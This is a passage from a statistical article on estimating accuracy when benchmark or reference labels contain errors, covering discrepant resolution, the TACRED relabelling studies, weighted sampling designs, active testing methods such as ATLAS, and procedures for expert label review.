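| Specificity | 97.2% (171/176) | 100% (174/174) | 99.4% (168/169) |

The new test makes eight mistakes, and the established test makes seven of the same ones. Both tests miss the same six patients who have the condition and flag the same one who does not. The resolver never examines these seven patients, so the revised table shows only one of the new test's eight mistakes. This distorts the sensitivity estimate most, because the revised table counts the six missed patients as healthy. The new test appears to miss one of 46 sick patients, but it actually misses seven of 51.

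Resolving the disagreements made the estimate of overall accuracy worse. The original comparison counted eight of the new test's correct results as wrong and seven of its wrong results as correct. These errors almost cancelled out, so the 211 matches were only one short of the true 212. Discrepant resolution corrected the first eight errors but not the other seven, which raised the count to 219.

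The same procedure can improve the estimate when the numbers are different. In an example by Hawkins and colleagues with 3,000 specimens, the new test's sensitivity is 95.6% but appears to be 90% when scored against the reference. Resolving every disagreement would give 98.6%, which is too high but closer to the truth. The reference test misses 240 positive specimens that the new test detects, and both tests miss 60. In the FDA's example, the established test misses five patients that the new test detects, and both miss six. An evaluator who has examined only the disagreements knows how many positives the reference alone missed, but not how many both tests missed, and so can't tell whether the revision helped.

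### Why the revised score cannot fall

When reviewers check only disagreements, their corrections can only add matches, because nobody rechecks the labels the model already matched. Suppose a model matches *A* of *n* labels, and reviewers change *k* of the other labels to the model's answers. The score rises from *A*/*n* to (*A* + *k*)/*n*, or stays the same if the reviewers never side with the model.

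Sensitivity behaves the same way. Let *a* be the number of cases where both tests are positive and *c* the number where only the established test is, so that the apparent sensitivity is *a*/(*a* + *c*). Suppose the resolver confirms *x* cases that only the new test called positive, and rejects *y* of the *c* cases. The revised sensitivity is

(*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *x* + *c* − *y*)

Adding *x* to the top and bottom of the fraction moves it closer to 1, and subtracting *y* from the bottom raises it further. In the FDA's example, 40/44 becomes 45/46. The same argument applies to specificity, with positive and negative results swapped.

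The FDA points out that apparent agreement would improve even if disagreements were resolved by coin flip. Nine flips would favour the new test 4.5 times on average, lifting agreement from 95.9% to 98.0%. Agreement would stay at 95.9% only if all nine flips favoured the established test, which has a one in 512 chance of happening. A higher score after such a review is therefore not evidence that the labels have improved.

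The same rule applies to benchmarks with more than two possible answers. If reviewers replace a label with a third answer, the model is still wrong, and if they accept both answers, it gains a match. The rule covers only the model whose disagreements the reviewers checked. Another model can lose points if it matched a label that they changed.

The practice has continued despite the guidance. In *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a study in Chinese hospitals, two assays disagreed about chlamydia in 11 urine samples, and DNA sequencing supported the assay under evaluation in three of them. The study then reported a sensitivity of 100.0% for urine "after discrepant resolution". An infection that both assays missed could not have lowered that figure. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* handled the problem better. It reported extra tests on the discrepant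 specimens but did not use the results to recalculate the panel's performance.

The FDA likewise recommends publishing the original table, with the resolver's findings shown separately beside it. It says the resolver must also examine at least some of the agreements to estimate sensitivity and specificity without bias. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, found several modified versions of discrepant resolution that do this.

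### What the disagreements alone reveal

A review of disagreements does provide one useful figure, which is how much more or less accurate the model is than the reference labels. Let *A* now be the number of agreements in which both are right. Among the disagreements, let *M* be the number where only the model is right, *R* the number where only the reference is right, and *B* the number where both answers are acceptable. Then

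model's accuracy = (*A* + *B* + *M*) / *n*

reference's accuracy = (*A* + *B* + *R*) / *n*

difference = (*M* − *R*) / *n*

Agreements contribute equally to both accuracies, so they cancel out of the difference. Shared errors, and disagreements where neither answer is right, add nothing to either accuracy. In the FDA's example, the difference is (8 − 1)/220, or 3.2 percentage points. The totals in the full table give the same result, since the new test is right for 212 patients and the established test for 205.

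This result seems to contradict the FDA's statement that resolving disagreements can show which test is right more often, but "you cannot quantify how much more". The appendix to the guidance says more specifically that the *relative* size of the difference is unknown and that the difference does not carry over to another population. Both points are correct, and the first is easy to check by varying the number of shared errors while keeping the nine disagreements unchanged.

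| Shared errors | New test's mistakes | Established test's mistakes | Ratio | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 | 8.0 | 3.2 points |
| 7 (the true number) | 8 | 15 | 1.9 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 51 | 58 | 1.1 | 3.2 points |

The established test makes about twice as many mistakes as the other test, but someone who saw only the resolver's verdicts might conclude that it makes eight times as many. With 50 shared errors, the two tests would be almost equally bad. The difference in accuracy is the same in every row.

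The differences in sensitivity and specificity also remain unknown. Among the disagreements, the new test is right about five patients with the condition, and the established test is right about one. The difference in sensitivity is therefore 4 divided by the number of patients who have the condition. That number, 51, appears only in the full table. It makes the difference 7.8 percentage points. For specificity, the difference is 3/169, or 1.8 percentage points. This is why the FDA says the evaluator needs to know either the truth for every patient or how common the condition is.

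The difference in overall accuracy is an average of these two differences, weighted by how many patients have the condition, so it changes with the population. The FDA also gives a version of its example with four times as many healthy patients, in which both tests perform as before on sick and on healthy people. Out of 727 patients, only the new test is right for 17, and only the established test is right for one. The new test's lead in accuracy shrinks from 3.2 to 2.2 points. Likewise, a team cannot infer a model's lead over the reference labels on its own data from the lead on one benchmark.

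The disagreements also set an upper limit on the model's accuracy. If the reviewers check every disagreement and are always right, the true accuracy is the revised score minus the share of shared errors, or 99.5% minus 3.2% in the FDA's example. The revised score is therefore the upper limit, which the model reaches only if there are no shared errors. Someone who already knows the reference's accuracy can calculate the model's accuracy by adding the difference between the two, as found in the review. In the example, 93.2% plus 3.2 points gives the correct 96.4%.

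The difference in accuracy between outputs and labels is valid only if a matching output and label are both right or both wrong. That holds if each case has one right answer and a match means that both gave the same answer. It fails if a lenient checker accepts "a heart drug" as a match for "digoxin", because the label may be correct and the output inadequate. When reviewers can't settle some disagreements, the difference becomes a range. With 20 unsettled cases out of 1,000, it could be up to two percentage points higher or lower.

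The reviewers must also be right. Each disagreement they decide for the wrong side changes the margin between the two sides by two. If the resolver in the FDA's example had wrongly backed the new test twice, the true split would be six to three, and the difference 1.4 points instead of 3.2. The FDA warns that a resolver that is not a reference standard provides little or no usable information, and that repeating either of the original tests provides none. Asking a model to recheck its own answers is the equivalent mistake in AI evaluation.

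Finally, the reviewers must see either all the disagreements or a random sample of them. With a random sample, the estimated difference in accuracy is the share of all cases that are disagreements, multiplied by the gap between how often the model is right and how often the label is right in the sample. Suppose a model disagrees with 1,500 of 10,000 labels, and experts review 200 of these disagreements at random. They find the model right in 60, the label right in 130 and neither right in 10. The estimate is 15% × (30% − 65%), so the model is about five percentage points less accurate than the labels.

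Suppose the experts had instead reviewed the 200 highest-scoring disagreements, and found the model right in 120 and the label right in 70. The same formula would then put the model almost four points ahead. A ranking is meant to put wrong labels first, so the better it works, the more this calculation favours the model.

Chance matters when the numbers are small, even if reviewers check every disagreement and every verdict is correct. If the FDA's two tests were equally accurate, a split at least as lopsided as eight to one would occur about 4% of the time. The 3.2-point difference has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 5.8 points.

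### TACRED: what a review of hard cases says about the rest

TACRED is a widely used benchmark for relation extraction, the task of finding how two people, organisations or other things in a sentence are related. Each of its 106,264 sentences has two marked phrases and a label such as "employee of" or "city of birth". About 80% are labelled "no relation", meaning that the sentence expresses none of the listed relations. Crowd workers chose the labels, and the benchmark's creators judged 93.3% of a random sample of 300 to be correct.

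In *TACRED Revisited*, Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig (2020) investigated whether label errors explained the many errors that models still made on TACRED. They ranked the test cases by how many of 49 models disagreed with the label. Trained linguists then checked all 1,923 cases where at least half of the models disagreed with the label, and revised the labels of 960, or 49.9%. One typical error gave Havana as Alan Gross's city of residence, based on a sentence about his arrest at Havana airport. The linguists also checked 427 control cases, where at least 39 models agreed with the label, and revised 38, or 8.9%.

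The ranking clearly found wrong labels, but 8.9% is not a safe estimate of the error rate in the rest of the test set because of how Alt and colleagues chose the controls. They drew up to 20 cases for each type of label, so only 20 of the 427 controls were labeled "no relation", although that label makes up 79% of the test set. All 38 revisions were among the other 407 controls. They also took no controls from the middle of the ranking, where between 25 and 38 models had matched the label.

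The linguists did not check the remaining 13,159 test cases, 11,574 of which are labeled "no relation". The only evidence about those "no relation" labels is the 20 "no relation" controls, none of which needed revision. This evidence is weak, because even if 14% of such labels were wrong, a sample of 20 would contain no errors about one time in twenty. The next table shows how the total changes under different assumptions about the unchecked cases.

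| Assumption about the unchecked cases | Wrong labels in the test set | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None are wrong | 998 | 6% |
| 9.3% of the relation labels are wrong, as among the controls, and none of the "no relation" labels | 1,146 | 7% |
| 8.9% of all labels are wrong | 2,169 | 14% |
| 9.3% of the relation labels and 14% of the "no relation" labels are wrong | 2,766 | 18% |

*Calculated from the counts in TACRED Revisited, treating every revision as the correction of a wrong label.*

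The review results are compatible with every row. The true figure could be even higher, because the last three rows apply the controls' error rate to cases in the middle of the ranking, where errors are probably more common.

In *Re-TACRED*, Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) criticised the earlier sample as small and biased. They had the entire dataset re-annotated by crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, and the new labels differ from the old ones in 23.9% of sentences. This is less than half the rate among the hard cases, nearly three times the rate among the controls, and higher than the figure in every row of the table.

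Stoica and colleagues describe these labels as incorrect, but they also changed some of the definitions. They created a relation called "identity" for sentences like "Holly shows off her jewelry", where "Holly" and "her" refer to the same person. The old guidelines were unclear about such sentences, which make up nearly 10% of TACRED. If almost all of them received a new label, they would account for roughly two-fifths of the changes. Stoica and colleagues also merged two pairs of similar relations and broadened the one linking an organisation to a city, which used to require a headquarters there and now requires only a branch or office. An old label can therefore count as wrong in Re-TACRED even if it was right under the original rules.

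They also removed sentences, which may have pushed the rate in the other direction. They discarded 1,058 sentences that were not in English, then another 13,739 because of ambiguities that had made the workers disagree. Wrong labels may well have been more common among the ambiguous sentences. After both changes, 23.9% is not a reliable estimate of the original error rate. The gap between 23.9% and the 6.7% in the creators' check of 300 sentences is too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of that size is accurate to within about three or four points. The two projects must have applied different standards for what makes a label wrong.

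The kinds of correction also differ. Alt and colleagues changed a relation to "no relation" in about 49% of their revisions and did the reverse in 36%. In Re-TACRED, 75.3% of the changes replaced "no relation" with a relation, and only 16.1% went the other way. Shared errors would produce this pattern, because models trained on data in which four-fifths of the labels are "no relation" tend to give that answer. When a crowd worker overlooks a relation, the models often miss it too, and the case counts as an agreement. But the new definitions also add relations, and Stoica and colleagues do not report how much of the shift comes from each cause.

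Both projects tested SpanBERT, a language model that was not among the 49 used for the ranking. They measured its F1 score, which combines the share of relations a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. SpanBERT's score rose from 70.8 to 78.0 with the labels that Alt and colleagues had revised, although 85% of the test cases had not been rechecked. Stoica and colleagues trained SpanBERT on the old labels and tested it on the relations whose definitions they had not changed. Full re-annotation raised that score only from 75.0 to 78.9. A smaller gain would be expected if reviewing mainly disagreements inflates a score, but the two tests covered different relations and sentences, so the comparison is only suggestive.

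## Sampling agreements as well, and estimating error rates

Reviewers can estimate the number of shared errors by checking a random sample of the agreements. A few hundred cases are often enough, as long as the team knows each case's probability of being sampled. The calculations below assume that reviewers are always right.

### Four sampling designs

Suppose a team has 10,000 cases, of which 800 are disagreements, and can pay for 500 reviews. It could spend them in four ways.

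| Cases sent to reviewers | What the team can estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The 500 highest-scoring disagreements | Nothing beyond those 500 cases | The rest of the data remains unknown |
| 500 random disagreements | The difference in accuracy between model and labels | Neither accuracy is known by itself |
| Random samples of disagreements and of agreements | Both accuracies and the difference | Reviewers find fewer wrong labels |
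| Any case, with a chance that rises with its disagreement score | The same, sometimes more precisely | A misleading score makes the estimate worse |

Only the last two designs give every case a nonzero selection probability. Simple random sampling from all 10,000 cases would do this too, but the sample would contain only about 40 disagreements.

The FDA suggests a version of the third design for medical tests. If a laboratory cannot apply the reference standard to every patient, it can apply it to all the disagreements and to a random sample of the agreements. The agency warns that the usual formulas for sensitivity and specificity then give biased results, so the laboratory has to adjust for how it selected the patients.

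### Weighting each reviewed case

Suppose the team chooses the third design and sends reviewers 200 random disagreements and 300 random agreements. Among the disagreements, the reviewers find the model right in 110 cases, the reference right in 70 and neither right in 20. Among the agreements, they find six cases where both are wrong.

The model was right in 110 + 294 = 404 of the 500 reviewed cases, or 80.8%. This is much lower than its accuracy on the whole data set, because disagreements make up 40% of the sample but only 8% of the data.

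Weighting each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents corrects the imbalance. Reviewers saw one in four disagreements, so each reviewed disagreement represents four cases. They saw 300 of 9,200 agreements, so each reviewed agreement represents about 30.7 cases. A case's weight is 1 divided by its selection probability, which is why the method is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

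| Finding | Reviewed disagreements | × 4 | Reviewed agreements | × 30.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | – | – | 294 | 9,016 |
| Only model right | 110 | 440 | – | – |
| Only reference right | 70 | 280 | – | – |
| Both wrong | 20 | 80 | 6 | 184 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 300 | 9,200 |

The model is right in an estimated 9,016 + 440 = 9,456 cases, or 94.6%. The reference is right in an estimated 9,016 + 280 = 9,296, or 93.0%. The model's original score was 92.0%, the share of agreements. If the team had corrected only the disagreements, the model's score would have been 9,200 + 440 = 9,640 cases, or 96.4%, because the estimated 184 shared errors would have counted as correct.

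The same method works when every case has its own selection probability. Let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the model is right on case *i* and 0 if it is wrong, and let πᵢ be the case's selection probability. The estimated accuracy is

(1/*N*) Σ *y*ᵢ / πᵢ, summed over the reviewed cases

Case *i* adds *y*ᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution over many possible samples is therefore πᵢ × *y*ᵢ/πᵢ = *y*ᵢ, the same as if reviewers checked every case. This holds however unequal the probabilities are, as long as none is zero. A case that can never be sampled contributes nothing to the estimate, and reweighting the other cases cannot correct for its absence.

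Weighting also corrects estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In the FDA's example of 220 patients, both tests were positive for 40 patients and both negative for 171, and they disagreed on nine. Suppose a laboratory checks all nine disagreements, all 40 double positives and a random 57 of the 171 double negatives. Six of the double negatives have the condition, so a sample of one in three will contain two of them on average. If it does, the laboratory will find 47 patients with the condition, 44 of whom tested positive on the new test. The unweighted sensitivity is 44/47, or 93.6%. Counting each of the two patients with the condition found among the double negatives three times gives 44/51, or 86.3%, which is the true value.

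That result depends heavily on two patients. With one in the sample instead of two, the estimate would be 91.7%, and with three it would be 81.5%. Weighting removes the bias, but a few cases with large weights can make the estimate imprecise.

### How precise the estimate is

The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from one random sample to another. With random samples from two groups, the squared standard error of the model's accuracy is approximately

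*W*ₐ² *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*ₐ + *W*ᵈ² *g*(1 − *g*)/*n*ᵈ

*W*ₐ and *W*ᵈ are the shares of agreements and disagreements in the data, and *n*ₐ and *n*ᵈ are the numbers reviewed. The rate of shared errors among the agreements is *s*, and the share of disagreements in which the model is right is *g*. In the example, the first term is 0.92² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 300 = 0.0000553, and the second is 0.08² × 0.55 × 0.45 / 200 = 0.0000079. The square root of their sum is 0.0080, so the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the model's accuracy is 93.0% to 96.1%.

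The agreements contribute 87% of the squared standard error, even though reviewers checked more of them and almost all were right. One more shared error in the sample would lower the estimated accuracy by 0.3 points, while one more disagreement decided against the model would lower it by 0.04.

The formula is rough when reviewers find so few errors. An exact calculation for six errors in 300 gives the shared error rate a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%, or roughly 70 to 400 shared errors in the whole set.

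If reviewers find no errors among the 300 agreements, the first term of the formula becomes zero, which wrongly implies that the agreements add no uncertainty. But if 1% of agreements were shared errors, a random sample of 300 would contain none about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Finding no errors therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. There could still be some 90 shared errors, enough to lower the model's accuracy by 0.9 points. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after *n* reviews without an error is 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews.

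### Dividing the reviews between the two groups

The standard error is smallest under *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group reviews in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no finding true of a share *p* of a group, the standard deviation is √[*p*(1 − *p*)]. In the example, this is 0.14 for the agreements and 0.497 for the disagreements. Multiplying by the group sizes gives 1,288 and 398, so the agreements should get 76% of the reviews, or 382 of 500.

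The label is wrong in 65% of the disagreements and 2% of the agreements, so a disagreement is about 30 times as likely to expose a wrong label. But there are more than 11 times as many agreements as disagreements, which outweighs the agreements' smaller standard deviation.

| Disagreements reviewed | Agreements reviewed | Standard error of model's accuracy | Wrong labels found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
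| 500 | 0 | Cannot be estimated | 325 |
| 400 | 100 | 1.30 points | 262 |
| 200 | 300 | 0.80 points | 136 |
| 118 | 382 | 0.75 points | 84 |
| 40 | 460 | 0.87 points | 35 |

Switching from the 200–300 split to the one with the lowest standard error reduces that error by only 0.05 points, and the team would find 52 fewer wrong labels. A team that wants both an estimate and a list of labels to repair would do well to keep the 200–300 split. Both splits have a lower standard error than a simple random sample of 500, which has a standard error of 1.01 points. A simple random sample would need about 810 reviews to match the standard error of the 200–300 split.

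The best split of reviews depends on the shared error rate, which nobody knows beforehand. The agreements should get 310 reviews if that rate is 0.5% instead of 2%, and 417 reviews if it is 5%. Since the standard error changes little near the best split, a rough guess at the rate or a small pilot sample is usually good enough.

Reviewing every disagreement makes the accuracy estimate only slightly more precise. Checking all 800, along with the same 300 agreements, would reduce the standard error from 0.80 to 0.74 points. Using the 600 extra reviews on agreements instead would reduce it to 0.51 points.

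If the team instead wants to know how much more accurate the model is than the labels, every review should go to a disagreement, because agreements cancel out of that difference. In the example, the model is 1.6 points more accurate, with a standard error of 0.52 points from 200 random disagreements. Reviewing 500 would reduce the standard error to 0.33 points.

### Letting the score set the selection probability

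A disagreement score can also help to find shared errors. If the score is 1 minus the probability the model gives to the reference label, an agreement that the model was unsure about scores higher than one it was confident about. Suppose the 9,200 agreements include 1,200 unsure ones, of which 10% are shared errors, and 8,000 confident ones, of which 0.8% are. The overall rate is still 2%. Neyman allocation then gives these selection probabilities:

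| Group | Cases | Model wrong | Reviews | Selection probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements, model confident | 8,000 | 0.8% | 243 | 3% | 33 |
| Agreements, model unsure | 1,200 | 10% | 122 | 10% | 10 |
| Disagreements | 800 | 45% | 135 | 17% | 6 |

The standard error falls from 0.75 to 0.66 points with the same number of reviews. Almost half of the reviews still go to the confident agreements, although fewer than one in a hundred of them contains an error.

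The standard deviation within each group is a better guide to selection probability than the error rate because it rises more slowly. In this example, it is about six times as high for the disagreements as for the confident agreements, while the error rate is 56 times as high. Making the selection probability proportional to the error rate would allocate 331 reviews to the disagreements, 110 to the unsure agreements and only 59 to the confident ones. The confident group makes up 80% of the data, and with 59 reviews each error found there would represent 136 cases. The standard error would be 1.01 points, no better than for a simple random sample.

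Teams usually set a minimum selection probability to limit how much weight any one case can have. A case with a selection probability of 0.1% has a weight of 1,000, so in a set of 10,000, a single error in such a case would change the estimated accuracy by ten percentage points. With a minimum of 1%, it would change the estimate by one point. A team can set a minimum by choosing some cases at random. If it chooses 30% at random and the rest by score, every case has at least about 30% of the chance it would have in a simple random sample.

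### Using predictions in the estimate

Statisticians developed these ideas for a slightly different problem, where a team has no labels yet and wants to know which ones to collect. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) let a model guide the choice of test cases for experts to label. Choosing cases this way biases a plain average, and the paper shows how weighting can remove the bias while also making the estimate more precise. The program picks the cases one at a time, and the *m*-th case gets the weight

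*v* = 1 + [(*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)] × [1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1]

where *N* is the number of cases, *M* the number of planned reviews and *q* the probability with which the program picked this case from those remaining. If all remaining cases were equally likely, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. A case picked with half that probability gets a weight of almost 2.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, add a prediction for every case, including those nobody reviews. If *f*ᵢ is the predicted value of *y*ᵢ, the estimate is

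(1/*N*) [Σ *f*ᵢ over all cases + Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)/πᵢ over the reviewed cases]

The first sum is the estimate from the predictions alone, and the second corrects it using the errors that reviewers find. If the predictions put a model's accuracy at 96% on a set of 10,000 items, and the weighted corrections add up to −140, the estimate is 94.6%. The corrections offset the predictions' mistakes on average, so even poor predictions do not bias the estimate. Better predictions make it more precise because they leave less to correct. In the best case in their experiments, Zrnic and Candès needed over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

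For a fixed set of cases, and if the program decides separately whether to review each one, the squared standard error is

(1/*N*²) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² (1/πᵢ − 1), summed over all cases

Confidently wrong predictions with low selection probabilities add the most to the sum. When the model is nearly certain and wrong, (*y*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)² is almost 1. Such an error adds about 1 to the sum if its selection probability is 50%, and about 99 if the probability is 1%.

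Zrnic and Candès set the selection probability in proportion to the model's uncertainty. For yes-or-no questions, they measure this as twice the smaller of the two predicted probabilities. A case with a 25% predicted chance of "yes" is therefore 25 times as likely to be sampled as one with a 1% chance. If both predictions are well calibrated, the standard deviation of the answer is only about four times as large for the first case, so the rule samples confident cases too rarely.

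Ma and Candès (2026) address this weakness in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*. They say the original method can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, so OPAL learns from data how steeply the selection probability should rise with uncertainty, instead of assuming the two are proportional. They tested it on chest X-rays, comparing how common an enlarged heart is in patients above and below 40. OPAL's estimate was about as precise as one made without predictions from nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels.

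Other successors have had mixed results. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to guess the true answers, and more often sample cases where those guesses disagree most with the model under test. They estimate the model's average loss, which, unlike accuracy, also depends on the model's confidence. With the same number of labels, the typical error of their estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling.

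Their method performed poorly in one test on sentences from film reviews, and they traced the problem to wrong labels. Of the 45 sentences where the model's loss was highest, 75% had a wrong label, and the method worked again after they removed the 136 with the highest loss. A likely reason is that a confident second model gives mislabelled sentences a low selection probability, so when one does enter the sample, its large apparent loss gets a large weight. Anyone who uses active testing to audit a benchmark therefore needs new expert verdicts, because the stored labels are what is in doubt.

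Using a model to choose cases can also work worse than choosing them at random. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) found that random sampling beat the older weighted method on two sets of photographs, probably because the guiding model was bad at predicting where losses would be high. Their own method subtracts an easily computed prediction of each loss before weighting the remainder, and mixes in some random sampling. It generally did better than both random sampling and the older method.

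*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that picks each new case from all those remaining and updates the predictions after every label. On seven data sets, the method was usually more precise than an earlier one that considers cases in a fixed order and cannot return to those it skips. But on two of the seven it was less precise than plain random sampling, and on three it was less precise than random sampling combined with predictions. On those three, the updates tended to make the predictions worse.

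A more serious problem appeared in an eighth data set of 142,404 card payments, of which only 223 were fraudulent. The model gave 39 of the frauds a fraud probability below 1%. With about 3,560 labels, intervals meant to contain the true fraud rate 95% of the time did so only 65% of the time for the new method and 63% for the method of Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, compared with 92% for random sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples often missed the frauds that the model had confidently misjudged. A sample that misses them gives too low a fraud rate and too small a standard error, so nothing in the results reveals the problem. The problem occurred even though random sampling made up half of the selection rule.

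Shared errors can closely resemble these frauds, since they are rare and the model may be very confident about them. Random samples of agreements and disagreements are therefore a safe default for a one-off review. Predictions can still be used to make the estimate more precise, without being used to choose which cases reviewers see.

### Adaptive auditing with ATLAS

All the designs so far fix the number of reviews in advance. Many teams would rather start reviewing, watch the estimate settle and stop once it is precise enough. With ordinary 95% intervals this is not valid, because someone who recalculates the interval after every review has many chances to stop at a misleading one. Lin and colleagues, whose work on wildlife records also weights errors by their consequences, developed a method called ATLAS that allows it. To estimate the share of wrong labels, it works as follows:

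1. The program divides the records into groups, called strata. For the wildlife data, each stratum contains all records with the same submitted label, such as "lion".
2. It predicts how often the labels in each stratum are wrong. It starts at 50% everywhere and learns from each verdict. Adding the errors found so far to those predicted among the other records gives a provisional error rate.
3. It picks a stratum at random. In 30% of draws, the chance depends only on the number of unreviewed records, which guarantees a minimum of random sampling. In the other 70%, it depends on that number multiplied by the predicted standard deviation, as in Neyman allocation.
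4. An expert checks a random record from that stratum. The program compares the verdict with its prediction, weights the difference by the inverse of the selection probability and adds it to the provisional rate.
5. It updates the interval and stops if the interval is narrow enough.

Suppose 10,000 records have a provisional error rate of 12%. The program picks a stratum with 500 unreviewed records and selects one of them at random. The stratum had a 10% chance of being picked, so the selected record represents 500/0.10 = 5,000 records, or half of the data. The stratum's predicted error rate is 40%. If the record's label is wrong, it differs from the prediction by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the estimate becomes 12% + 0.5 × 60% = 42%. If the label is right, the estimate becomes 12% − 0.5 × 40% = −8%. Neither number is a sensible error rate by itself, but over all the records the program could have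 picked, the estimates average out to the true rate, even if the predictions are wrong.

The interval comes from a betting argument. For each possible error rate, the program keeps two imaginary accounts that start with 1 unit each. One gains when the results are higher than that rate, and the other when they are lower. The program sets each stake before it reads the verdict. If the rate is the true one, the bets are fair, and an account that never goes below zero has at most a 1 in 44 chance of ever reaching 44 units. ATLAS rules out a rate when either of its accounts reaches about 44, and the remaining rates form the interval. Since each rate has two accounts, the chance of ever ruling out the true rate is at most 4.5%, which gives 95.5% confidence. This limit covers the whole audit, so the team can stop whenever it likes.

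Lin and colleagues simulated audits on four data sets that already had corrected labels and counted how many reviews it took to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points.

| Method | Wildlife (33,403 labels) | CIFAR-10N (50,000) | ImageNet (30,908) | News text (301,353) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 603 | 790 | 1,394 | 281 |
| ATLAS with random sampling only | 814 | 980 | 1,539 | 293 |
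| Earlier method, random sampling | 4,021 | 4,035 | 2,216 | 435 |
| Earlier method, sampling in proportion to predicted error | Over 5,000 | Over 5,000 | 1,671 | 1,575 |

*Median number of reviews over 100 simulated audits. All four methods allow the team to stop at any time.*

On the wildlife labels, ATLAS needed a median of 603 reviews, compared with 4,021 for the earlier random-sampling method. Most of this saving comes from the predictions and the way ATLAS builds the interval, because it needed only 814 reviews even with records chosen at random. Choosing records by priority saved a further 26% on the wildlife data, but only 4% on the news text. It helps most when uncertainty about the labels varies widely between strata.

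The CIFAR-10N test is the closest to a review of disagreements. Each photograph had a submitted label and two more from other annotators, and the strata depended partly on whether these matched the submitted one. A model's output could serve the same purpose as the two extra labels, which would put agreements and disagreements in separate strata.

Being able to stop at any time requires extra reviews. An ordinary interval, with a sample size fixed in advance, would have needed 748 random reviews for ImageNet and 119 for the news text, both fewer than ATLAS needed. For the wildlife data, it would have needed 1,481. These figures are calculated from the true variance, which a real team would have to guess, and from an approximation that can fail when errors are rare.

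Bad predictions make ATLAS slower but do not invalidate its intervals. When Lin and colleagues made the wildlife predictions strongly overconfident, the audit took 1,260 reviews, compared with 883 for random sampling with the same predictions. Underconfident predictions did almost no harm. Reversing the program's ranking of uncertain strata for just the first 100 reviews made the audit 17% slower than random sampling. Early mistakes slow the audit because they use up reviews on the wrong strata.

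A team willing to rely on a statistical model of how labels go wrong can need far fewer reviews. To estimate the wildlife diversity score to within 5%, ATLAS needed a median of 1,625 reviews, while a Bayesian version needed 250. The Bayesian version's intervals contained the true score when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 simulated audits. But they contained it at every check in only 71, so a team that stopped at a different point would have less assurance that the interval contained the true score.

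## Running the expert review

Weighting corrects for how a team chose its cases, but not for wrong verdicts. Reviewers may favour an answer because they know it came from an expert or a strong model, or doubt a label because somebody has already flagged it. A team can reduce both risks by controlling what reviewers know at each stage.

| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer records |
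|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The case, the question and the decision rules | An answer and a confidence level |
| Comparison | The output and the reference label in random order, without their sources, plus the evidence | A verdict, a confidence level and a reason |
| Escalation, if reviewers split | The same material, then the earlier reviewers' reasons | A final verdict, or "undecidable" |

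At the comparison stage, reviewers choose "answer 1", "answer 2", "neither", "both" or "cannot decide". A program then converts the choice into one of the five verdicts.

### Matching reviewers to cases

Some cases need knowledge that a careful generalist lacks. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers recheck ImageNet's validation labels to produce a new set called ReaL. The workers struggled with animal species, so for images labelled as animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote alongside the five workers' votes. This added some expertise, since the original labels drew on specialist websites, but it also counted the label under review as evidence of its own correctness.

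Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, describe a later relabelling called ReImageNet. Seven trained annotators each worked on groups of related classes, where possible on subjects they already knew. Even so, one photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper was hard to identify. It showed a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost the same, and the team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

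Specialists are expensive. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, paid general practitioners $130 an hour to check medical answers written by chatbots. Also, when cases are assigned by expertise, a high error rate in one subject may only reflect a strict reviewer. Giving all reviewers a few of the same cases reveals differences in strictness.

### Writing the question and the rules

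Reviewers can miss an error when asked "Is this label correct?", so "What does this show?" is a better first question, although it takes longer to answer. The workers who first labelled ImageNet saw a photograph and confirmed whether it showed a given class. Beyer and colleagues point out that a label can look plausible until one sees the alternatives, and give the example of a school bus labelled "passenger car".

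Reviewers also have to apply the same standard as the original annotators, or the team will count differences in the rules as annotation errors. In Cecil and Freedman's project, the first annotators did not have to check references, but the instructions for the medical experts who rechecked the text allowed them to count a nonexistent publication as a minor inaccuracy. These experts commented on citations in 21% of the sections where they found an error, so some of the "missed" errors were never part of the annotators' task.

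Nobody can foresee every rule a review will need. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the result then depended on how hard each person looked. One annotator might zoom in on a tiny minivan below a hot-air balloon, and another might not. The team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight, and also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Because these changes came partway through the work, annotators are now going over the finished images again. A pilot on cases outside the sample will reveal many such questions while they are still easy to settle. If a rule changes during the main review, reviewers should check the affected cases again.

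### Hiding why a case was selected

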